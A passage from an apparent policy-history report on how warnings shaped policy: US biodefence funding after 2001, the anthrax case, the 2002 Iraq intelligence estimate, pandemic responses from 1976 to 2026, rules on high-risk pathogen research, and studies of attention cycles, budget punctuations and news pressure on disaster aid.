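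On 10 January 2002 Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, which added to spending that was already rising, according to the public health history *Giants on Clay Feet*. The table gives federal spending on civilian biodefence in billions of dollars, and shows Project BioShield separately because Congress provided its money in large blocks. The figures up to 2005 come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), minus the Defense Department's share. Those from 2006 on come from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013), which counts some Defense Department programmes as civilian, so the two parts of the series do not match exactly.

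| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.6 | None |
| 2002 | 3.9 | None |
| 2003 | 4.6 | None |
| 2004 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 5.8 | None |
| 2007 | 5.5 | None |
| 2008 | 5.5 | None |
| 2009 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | 5.7 | None |
| 2011 | 5.7 | None |
| 2012 | 5.6 | None |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5.9 | None |
| 2014 (request) | 6.4 | 0.25 |

Biodefence spending rose more than sixfold in one year and stayed high for over a decade, which few warnings achieve. But by Sell and Watson's count, only $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion budgeted from 2001 to 2014 went to programmes solely for biodefence. The rest also supported hospitals, disease surveillance and basic research on infections.

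Project BioShield was meant to encourage companies to develop treatments for anthrax and smallpox, which they had little reason to do because almost nobody would buy one unless there was an attack. The government set aside $5.6 billion over ten years and promised to buy such products, in some cases before regulators had licensed them. The first large contract, for $877 million worth of anthrax vaccine, went to a small company called VaxGen, but officials cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed its deadlines. That year Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which supports companies earlier in development and also covers natural pandemics.

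### More laboratories and the suspect inside one

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases spent part of the new money on two national and 13 regional containment laboratories, according to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*. Its director, Anthony Fauci, argued that the research would also help against natural diseases. In 2005 more than 750 scientists signed an open letter saying that the research was displacing more useful work. By their count, the institute's grants for research on likely bioweapon agents had risen from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 since 2001, while grants for other dangerous microbes had fallen.

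The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, had sent the letters, and the Justice Department (2010) stated that he had acted alone. If so, the attack came from inside the kind of laboratory whose numbers the government went on to increase, a concern beyond the weak oversight that GAO's auditors had criticised. Congress acted on the danger from insiders with a law of June 2002, which required laboratories to register the most dangerous pathogens and made everyone who handled them pass a security check. But such checks might not have stopped Ivins, a trusted expert who had worked at the institute for two decades.

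Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a government settlement worth about $5.8 million. Much of the scientific case against Ivins rested on a few rare mutations in the spores, which investigators traced to a flask in his care. In 2011 a National Research Council panel agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which several laboratories used, but found that the genetic evidence could not rule out other sources. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) quotes the panel's vice chair, David Relman, as saying that the evidence supported a link to the flask but did not demonstrate it. The panel's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as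 stated".

The panel examined only the science, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours alone in the laboratory before the letters were mailed. The argument about laboratories does not depend entirely on his guilt. Researchers had been sharing the strain in the letters since the early 1980s, so the spores very probably descended from some laboratory's stock, whoever mailed them.

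### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The fear of another attack also changed how American leaders thought about Iraq. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed United Nations inspectors until they left in 1998. In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a national estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The intelligence agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of the committee's later report. They finished the estimate on 1 October, after about three weeks.

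The main conclusions appear in its *Key Judgments* (2002):

- Iraq had chemical weapons, probably between 100 and 500 metric tons of agent, and had resumed making them.
- Its biological weapons programme was active and mostly larger than before the 1991 Gulf War, with mobile production units that could evade inspectors.
- Most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad.
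- It was developing drones that were probably meant to deliver biological agents.

Analysts claimed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast, and low confidence about whether Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, would ever give such weapons to al-Qaeda. They also thought he was holding back from attacking the United States for fear of provoking a war and would be more likely to try if an invasion threatened his regime, which was an argument against invading.

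Three agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a full nuclear weapons programme, and called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The main evidence for the programme was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were unsuitable, and the State Department's bureau thought they were much more likely to be for artillery rockets. Air Force intelligence, which knew most about drones, thought Iraq's were mainly for reconnaissance.

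Three days after the secret estimate, the CIA released a public white paper with almost identical conclusions, according to the committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The CIA's public version left out many of the qualifying phrases and did not name the agencies that disagreed.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about a uranium sale from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, that the tubes were for rockets, and that Iraq had no significant chemical or biological stocks. But the group's head, Charles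 Duelfer, found that Saddam wanted to resume some programmes once sanctions ended.

Bush appointed the WMD Commission, which investigated the error and reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* calls the main judgments "all wrong", apart from the finding that Iraq had missiles of forbidden range. It traces the mistake partly to analysts having badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, which led them to assume afterwards that Iraq was hiding weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated the explanation as a cover story. Nearly all the evidence for the mobile laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Doubts about him never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used the claims in a speech to the UN in February 2003.

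### Whether the estimate caused the war

The order of events suggests that the estimate did not cause the war. Bush asked for updated war plans in November 2001. In July 2002 the head of British intelligence returned from Washington and told ministers that officials there now saw military action as inevitable, and in August Cheney said publicly that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The White House had not asked for a national estimate. After Duelfer's findings, Bush still defended the invasion, saying that Saddam had been a risk the country could not afford to take "after 9/11" (The Christian Science Monitor, *A final take on Iraqi WMD*). The WMD Commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, but its mandate did not cover how policymakers used those judgments.

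The estimate probably did more to win support for the war than to prompt it. Congress authorised the use of force on 10 and 11 October 2002, within days of receiving the estimate. Its influence on the vote is uncertain, though, because congressional aides later said that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. The belief that Iraq had forbidden weapons was much older than the estimate, and other countries' intelligence services shared it. The administration would have struggled to persuade Congress or Britain without that belief, but it would probably have gone to war even if the estimate had never been written. The missile gap of the late 1950s was also a false alarm that leaders wanted to act on, but it led to surplus missiles rather than war. The war in Iraq had killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians by the end of 2011.

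The mistaken Iraq estimate also made later intelligence warnings harder to believe. In August 2013 the British Parliament refused to support strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and members cited Iraq repeatedly in the debate. In the winter of 2021 to 2022 some European officials doubted accurate American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly because of Iraq.

### Applying the five tests

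The attacks of September 2001 were a catastrophe, but the table includes them because governments also treated them as a warning of worse to come. The table's entries on attention are based on hearings, inquiries and later laws.

| Warning | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center bombing, 1993 | Only through the trials | Some, for the FBI | Little | No | No | Prosecution |
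| Tokyo subway attack, 1995 | Yes, among specialists | Some | Yes, in Japan and the US | No | Unclear | Defence, some restraint |
| Hart–Rudman report, 2001 | Little before September | No | Not until 2002 | Yes, but only after the attacks | No | None at first |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No | None at first |
| Brief of 6 August 2001 | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| September 2001 attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the Department of Homeland Security | Probably, for hijackings | Defence and war |
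| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Yes | Yes, billions a year | Yes | Yes, BARDA | Unknown | Defence, some restraint |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Yes | Yes, for the war | Yes, an authorisation of force | No | The claimed danger did not exist | War |

Al-Qaeda has not carried out another attack on the scale of September 2001 in the United States. The new defences deserve some of the credit, but so do the campaign against its leaders abroad and the greater willingness of passengers to fight back, now that they expect hijackers to kill them. The effect of defences against biological attacks is even harder to judge, because nobody in the United States died in one in the 20 years before the anthrax letters or the 20 years after them.

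## Pandemic warnings, 1976 to 2026

Natural outbreaks have given governments more frequent warnings than biological attacks have. The danger of a pandemic was also easier to imagine, because the influenza pandemic of 1918 had killed tens of millions of people. The US government usually responded to these warnings with large sums within months, then let the funding run down once the outbreak faded. The 1976 warning was a false alarm, and the government's response to it did harm.

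### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. Laboratory tests showed that he and several others had caught a strain normally found in pigs and similar to the 1918 pandemic virus. Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns.

David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the swine flu vaccination campaign. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), they explain why they thought the decision on vaccination could not wait. Companies grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they could not resume production for several months. People under 50 had no antibodies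 to the new strain. On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers recommended a national campaign, though one of them wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it. A memorandum to the health secretary argued that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

President Ford announced the campaign after meeting a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. Congress appropriated $137 million. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government took on the risk of lawsuits over side effects, and Congress agreed in August. Sencer and Millar think this dispute convinced many people that something was wrong with the vaccine. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines, but the Surgeon General's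 office had sent it back with the handwritten note "This is not a problem."

The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Some cases occur in any population, but there seemed to be more than usual. With no sign of swine flu anywhere, officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. The pandemic never came, and CDC researchers later estimated the vaccine's risk at just under one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in all.

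A new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Sencer and Millar later argued that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. They had an obvious interest in defending the campaign, but its cost was small compared with that of a severe pandemic. Making the vaccine is easier to defend than giving it to everyone. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode for the new secretary, criticised officials for committing to both in March without deciding what evidence would make them stop.

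Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". The effect on officials is harder to trace. They still asked Congress for billions of dollars to fight influenza in 2005 and 2009, which is evidence against the common claim that 1976 made them timid. They did become more careful. When a different swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, the government ordered vaccine early and decided separately whether to use it.

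### SARS and the duty to report

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, and it understated the number of cases in Beijing until April. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries, infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Health workers stopped the outbreak in July by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

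China had not broken any clear rule. The International Health Regulations, which bind WHO's members, then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The members had asked for a revision in 1995, but progress was slow. In May 2005 they adopted new regulations, which took effect in 2007. Governments now had to assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours and notify WHO within another 24 if it might be an international emergency. WHO could also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them.

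SARS probably sped up and strengthened the revision. As after Chernobyl, a government's secrecy had exposed the lack of a duty to warn other countries, and a draft was already in progress. But the regulations had no penalties. They gave countries until 2012 to build the required laboratories and surveillance systems, and only about a fifth reported meeting that deadline.

Interest in SARS did not last. By 2016, a Houston team led by Peter Hotez had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials but could not find funding for them. Other coronavirus research continued and later helped scientists design Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence.

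### Bird flu and the $7.1 billion request

The influenza strain H5N1 killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997 and spread widely among birds in Asia from 2003. It rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections died, and health officials feared it would adapt to spread between humans. President Bush read a history of the 1918 pandemic in the summer of 2005 and pressed his staff for a plan.

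On 1 November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, mostly to expand domestic vaccine production. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) lists other events that helped the request. In October 2004 a production failure had cut off half the country's supply of ordinary flu vaccine, and Hurricane Katrina had just raised doubts about the country's readiness for any disaster. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion the following June, for a total of $6.1 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness* (2006).

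Congress had evidently learned from 1976, because before any emergency arose it protected makers of pandemic vaccines from lawsuits. But it dropped a Senate proposal for a $289 million fund to compensate people injured by those vaccines.

Pandemic influenza funding at the Department of Health and Human Services rose from $182 million in fiscal 2005 to $5.7 billion in fiscal 2006, then fell to $100 million in fiscal 2007. The department could spend the 2006 money over several years, so the fall was less steep than it looks. Attempts to add more money in 2007 failed. Congress included $625 million in a war-funding bill, which Bush vetoed in a dispute over Iraq. The replacement bill left the money out, and the administration had objected to treating bird flu as an emergency again. In November, Bush vetoed another spending bill that contained $764 million for pandemic preparations.

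Without the bird flu scare, the government would probably have kept spending about $100 million a year, the amount it had requested in 2003 and 2004. The extra money expanded vaccine factories and stockpiles, but in 2009 most of the pandemic vaccine still arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The government also handed out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile that year and never replaced most of them.

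### Ebola and the grants to states

An epidemic of Ebola, a virus that spreads through contact with body fluids, began in Guinea in late 2013 and killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. In the autumn of 2014 a man who had travelled from Liberia died of it in Dallas, and two of his nurses caught it but recovered. On 5 November President Obama asked Congress for $6.18 billion (Lister 2014, *The Administration's Supplemental Request for Ebola and Other Infectious Diseases*). Until then, Congress had provided the Department of Health and Human Services with only $88 million for the response.

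Obama signed a bill with $5.4 billion for Ebola on 16 December, of which $3.7 billion was for work abroad, according to KFF's *The U.S. Global Health Budget*. The cases in Texas probably explain the speed, since the epidemic had already been out of control for months. The bill also funded the start of a five-year effort to help countries in Africa and elsewhere detect outbreaks, according to KFF's *The U.S. Response to Ebola*.

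A year later the emergency had largely passed, and KFF reports that the government had committed about $2.0 billion of the money to the international response. In early 2016 the Zika virus, which can cause birth defects, was spreading in the Americas. Some members of Congress saw the unspent Ebola money as a source of funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Status of the Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* notes that the Obama administration moved part of it to Zika while its request for new money was pending. The Ebola effort did produce one lasting protection, a vaccine that researchers tested in Guinea in 2015 and regulators approved in 2019.

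The regular grants that prepare the country for any outbreak shrank over the same years. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, Congress had greatly increased funding for state and local health departments. These grants fell from $940 million in fiscal 2002 to $651 million in fiscal 2016, according to a public health advocacy group's figures reported by HSToday. A separate programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in fiscal 2004 to $255 million in fiscal 2016. By November 2025 the White House wanted to end the hospital programme. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025) reports that Texas alone had received more than $20 million from it that year, and that a state spokesperson doubted Texas could replace the money soon.

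### Covid-19 and the $65 billion plan

Covid-19 caused about seven million reported deaths worldwide, including about 1.2 million Americans. WHO estimated that nearly 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The U.S. government's 2005 influenza plan had estimated up to 1.9 million American deaths in a severe pandemic, so the scale should not have surprised officials. In 2019, HHS ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise exposed shortages of masks and confusion over which agency was in charge. Its draft report was a few months old when the real outbreak began.

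Congress spent more than $4 trillion on the Covid-19 response, mainly on relief for households and businesses. In September 2021 President Biden's advisers proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for the next pandemic. The largest share, about $24 billion, was for vaccines, with the aim of having one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Other parts would pay for treatments, tests, protective equipment and disease surveillance. The president's science adviser compared the plan to the Apollo programme.

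Congress never funded the plan. Biden asked for more in 2022, about $82 billion for HHS over five years, and Congress did not provide that either. In December 2022 it passed a smaller law that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, and it gave existing programmes modest increases. In 2023 the administration put $5 billion of existing relief money into better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. The outcome fits research suggesting that voters reward relief more than preparedness, though Congress was also wary of new spending as inflation rose.

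The Trump administration undid some of this in 2025. It left the new White House office almost without staff, and in August HHS cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines had been the fastest type to develop in 2020.

### New health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members amended the health regulations in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for preparedness. They took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but the United States had rejected them, and it left WHO on 22 January 2026.

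WHO's members also negotiated a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, and adopted it on 20 May 2025. It does not bind any country yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and it will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

The annex has to settle an old dispute. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of H5N1 because companies in rich countries could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is critical of the agreement, reports that in a pandemic each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them, at least half as a donation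 and the rest at affordable prices. The agreement also states that WHO cannot order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, May 2026, for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

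They also disagreed about who would control the samples. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes the African countries' proposal that states or regions keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need two contracts, one with the country or a regional centre for access and one with WHO for sharing the benefits. The proposal would give poorer countries more bargaining power, but the extra contracts could slow urgent research.

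Chernobyl led to two binding conventions in five months, while Covid-19 has not produced a new treaty in force after nearly seven years. The nuclear conventions mainly required governments to share information, whereas the pandemic agreement also concerns who gets scarce and valuable products. Covid-19 also lacks clear evidence of its cause, which The Option Space lists among the conditions that help a warning lead to an international agreement.

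### The origin dispute

One theory is that the pandemic began when the virus passed from animals to people, probably at a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and swabs taken there contained the virus and genetic material from susceptible animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The other theory is that the virus escaped from a laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related bat viruses, and the Chinese government has withheld records that investigators asked for. No one has shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough relative, before the outbreak.

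American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In 2023 most of those that took a view favoured natural infection with low confidence, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The Central Intelligence Agency moved to the laboratory theory in January 2025, also with low confidence. A WHO expert group found in June 2025 that the available evidence suggested an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident.

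The dispute affected policy because the US government had paid for some of the institute's research through a non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. In one experiment, mice became sicker after infection with an altered virus. Officials said the altered viruses were too distant from the pandemic virus to have become it, and that the work had not met the definition that would have triggered a special review. Critics concluded that the definition was too narrow. That criticism holds whichever theory is right, because the danger of such experiments does not depend on whether one caused this pandemic.

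### Rules on risky pathogen research

The debate over these experiments began well before Covid-19. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Such work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Supporters hope it will show which natural viruses to watch and help scientists design vaccines. Opponents think an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

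Government laboratories had several near misses in the summer of 2014. CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. That October the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and the related disease MERS. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

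The government lifted the pause in 2017 and set up a review panel within HHS. The panel is known to have reviewed three projects. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), it approved two that the pause had stopped, and both ended in 2019. It approved the third with extra precautions, but the researchers switched to safer methods. There are no public data on whether other researchers withdrew proposals to avoid a review, so it is hard to tell how much research the panel deterred.

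In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order to replace it and suspended funding for potentially dangerous work in the meantime. The replacement came more than a year later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, changed the rules in several ways:

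- It bans federal funding for work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban covers "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.
- It applies to any harmful biological agent, where earlier rules had relied on lists.
- A single independent board must review borderline proposals before an agency funds them.
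- A researcher whose project strays into banned work must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violations can cost an institution its federal life-science funding for up to five years.
- Work done purely on computers stays legal in most cases, and so does privately funded research. Stopping all such experiments in the country would take a new law.

Agencies had to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026 and adjust their grants by mid-January 2027. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the wording so uncertain that officials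 could apply it too loosely or too strictly. It adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

A second policy followed on 5 November, after concern that AI would make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rule replaces a voluntary system and takes effect in stages over 340 days. According to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, biosecurity experts found that the rule does not cover machines already in use and that the agency in charge has no assured budget for the work. The rule also leaves out everyone without federal money, a gap that Congress could close with legislation already drafted, according to NTI's *New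 U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

The 2014 pause clearly resulted from the accidents and the earlier ferret experiments. The later tightening is harder to attribute. In January 2020, before Covid-19 had spread widely, the government asked its advisers to review the rules, so some revision was coming anyway. The pandemic and the dispute over its origin probably turned a revision of the review system into an outright funding ban.

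### The five tests applied

The judgements about attention are based on budgets, inquiries and negotiations.

| Warning | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes | $137 million | Yes, on liability for that campaign | No | The feared pandemic did not come | Defence |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Little | Yes, the 2005 regulations | No new one | Partly | Defence |
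| H5N1, 2005 | Yes, then it faded | $6.1 billion | Yes, the liability shield | Partly, BARDA | Partly | Defence |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Yes, among specialists | No | No, conditions on funding | No, the Trump administration replaced the review panel | Unknown | Restraint |
| Ebola, 2014 | It faded within about a year | $5.4 billion | No | No new US agency | Yes, for Ebola | Defence |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | Trillions for relief, little of the $65 billion | Amended regulations, but the agreement is not in force | A White House office, now barely staffed | Unknown | Defence, and restraint of research |

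BARDA grew out of the bird flu scare as well as the anthrax letters. Its later record shows that funding can rise and fall with news coverage even while the danger persists. H5N1 began spreading among American dairy cattle in 2024 and infected dozens of farm workers. In May 2025 HHS cancelled contracts worth more than $700 million with the Covid-19 vaccine maker Moderna for a bird flu vaccine.

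## Research on when events change policy

Federal money for pandemics rose with each outbreak and fell afterwards. This one case cannot show whether other events follow the same pattern, or how much of the change in funding the outbreaks caused. Researchers have tried to answer both questions by studying many events at once. Older studies describe patterns in public attention, congressional hearings and budgets, while newer ones look for natural experiments, in which chance decides which events people notice or which places suffer them.

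### Cycles of attention

The economist Downs (1972) divided the issue-attention cycle into five stages. In the "pre-problem" stage, a bad condition exists and some experts may be worried, but the public takes little notice. The public then becomes alarmed and confident that the country can solve the problem. In the third stage people learn the cost of solving it, and in the fourth they lose interest. In the final "post-problem" stage, interest revives only occasionally.

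Downs thought a problem is usually far worse before the public becomes interested in it than afterwards. If he was right, public concern is a poor guide to danger. He also expected agencies and programmes founded during the period of alarm to outlive it, which is a reason to check whether each warning produced any that lasted.

Downs based his idea on his impressions of the environmental movement, without counting anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested it by tracking changes in the organisation of the US federal government. Reorganisation rose and fell in cycles, at different times in different policy areas, and peaked during or just after public concern did. The timing alone cannot show that concern caused the reorganisation, because officials who want a new agency may also stir up concern.

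### Organised groups

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland asked why some disasters change the agenda more than others. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings.

The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most useful, because both are natural disasters that can destroy a city. Seismologists and engineers had organised to seek more research and stronger buildings, and they used each earthquake to argue for both. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977. No comparable group had formed around hurricanes, so the hearings that followed them dealt mostly with relief and rebuilding. After oil spills, environmental groups pressed for new rules while the industry tried to limit the argument to the spill itself. After nuclear accidents, two organised camps disagreed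 about what the accident meant.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field, and that groups often try to widen or contain the debate afterwards. Both works support the view that an event needs organised people to make use of it, but they do not prove it, because the kinds of disaster also differ in other ways. For example, hurricanes return every year and forecasters can see them coming, which may make people less interested in prevention.

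Kingdon's model of policy windows rests on similar evidence. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the federal government, and he added case studies. According to a student summary by Mowl, he found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy. The 2016 review that criticised loose use of the model's terms counted 311 articles that had applied it between 2000 and 2013. This shows that researchers find the model useful, but a proper test would also have to include cases where a problem, a proposal and favourable politics were all present and policy did not change.

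### Budgets that stay still and then jump

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policies that barely change for years and then change abruptly. They tested the idea on budgets by calculating the year-to-year percentage change in every spending category and putting all the changes into one distribution.

If officials adjusted spending in proportion to the information they received, budget changes would roughly follow a bell curve, because the sum of many small, independent influences tends to follow one. Real budgets have far more tiny changes than a bell curve would, fewer moderate ones, and many more very large ones. Federal spending on civilian biodefence, for example, jumped in fiscal 2002 and then changed by no more than 18 per cent in any of the next 12 years.

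Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found this shape in many Western democracies, under presidents and parliaments and at different levels of government. The size of the effect varied with a country's institutions. Their explanation is that officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, and that committees, vetoes and settled habits resist change until pressure is strong enough to overcome them. On this account, a long series of warnings can have no visible effect until one not much worse than the others leads to a large response. The pipeline rules of 2021, which followed decades of computer break-ins, may be an example.

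The general shape of the distribution has held up better than the 2009 paper's claim that it follows a power law, a curve in which extreme changes are much more common than in a bell curve. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the usual way of plotting the data can mislead researchers into seeing a power law. Jones was also the lead author of the 2009 paper. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate about how to measure the extremes.

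A larger limitation for studying warnings is that the distribution of budget changes does not show why any particular jump happened. A war, an election, a change in accounting or a disaster can each produce one. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* identifies this as one drawback of moving away from case histories, but also points out that the method can cover an entire budget, which no case history can do.

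### How the Olympics affect disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television covered the shooting instead of the storm. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India on a quieter news day and was covered. Two days after that storm, the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released US aid, but the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

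*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines whether news coverage affected U.S. aid, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Simply comparing disasters on and off the news would not have isolated the effect of coverage, because worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", which affected coverage but had nothing to do with the victims' need. News pressure was the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

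Suppose 1,000 disasters happen in quiet news periods and 1,000 similar ones in busy periods, when the top three stories take up 2.4 more minutes. The starting figures below are round numbers close to the study's averages, and the differences come from its estimates.

| | Quiet periods | Busy periods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters that appeared on the news | 120 | 81 | 39 |
| Disasters that received US relief | 200 | 171 | 29 |

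Busy news in America cannot change how deadly a foreign flood is, and news pressure had no significant link in the data to the number of people killed or affected. So if missing coverage is the only reason for the missing relief, 39 lost stories led to 29 lost relief decisions, or about 0.74 per story. On that assumption, coverage raises the chance of relief by about 74 percentage points for a disaster that makes the news only when little else is happening.

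The preferred estimate, which also uses the Olympics and controls for severity, is 68 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 20 points to making aid nearly certain. The estimate applies only to these borderline disasters. Most disasters are either so bad that aid will come anyway or so small that it never will. Averaged over all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage is unlikely to add more than about 16 points.

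This reasoning assumes that busy news affects relief only through coverage, but a scandal or a war might also distract the officials who decide on aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore dropped the busiest third of each year and got a similar but much less precise estimate. Leaving out the politically contentious Summer Olympics of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 also made little difference.

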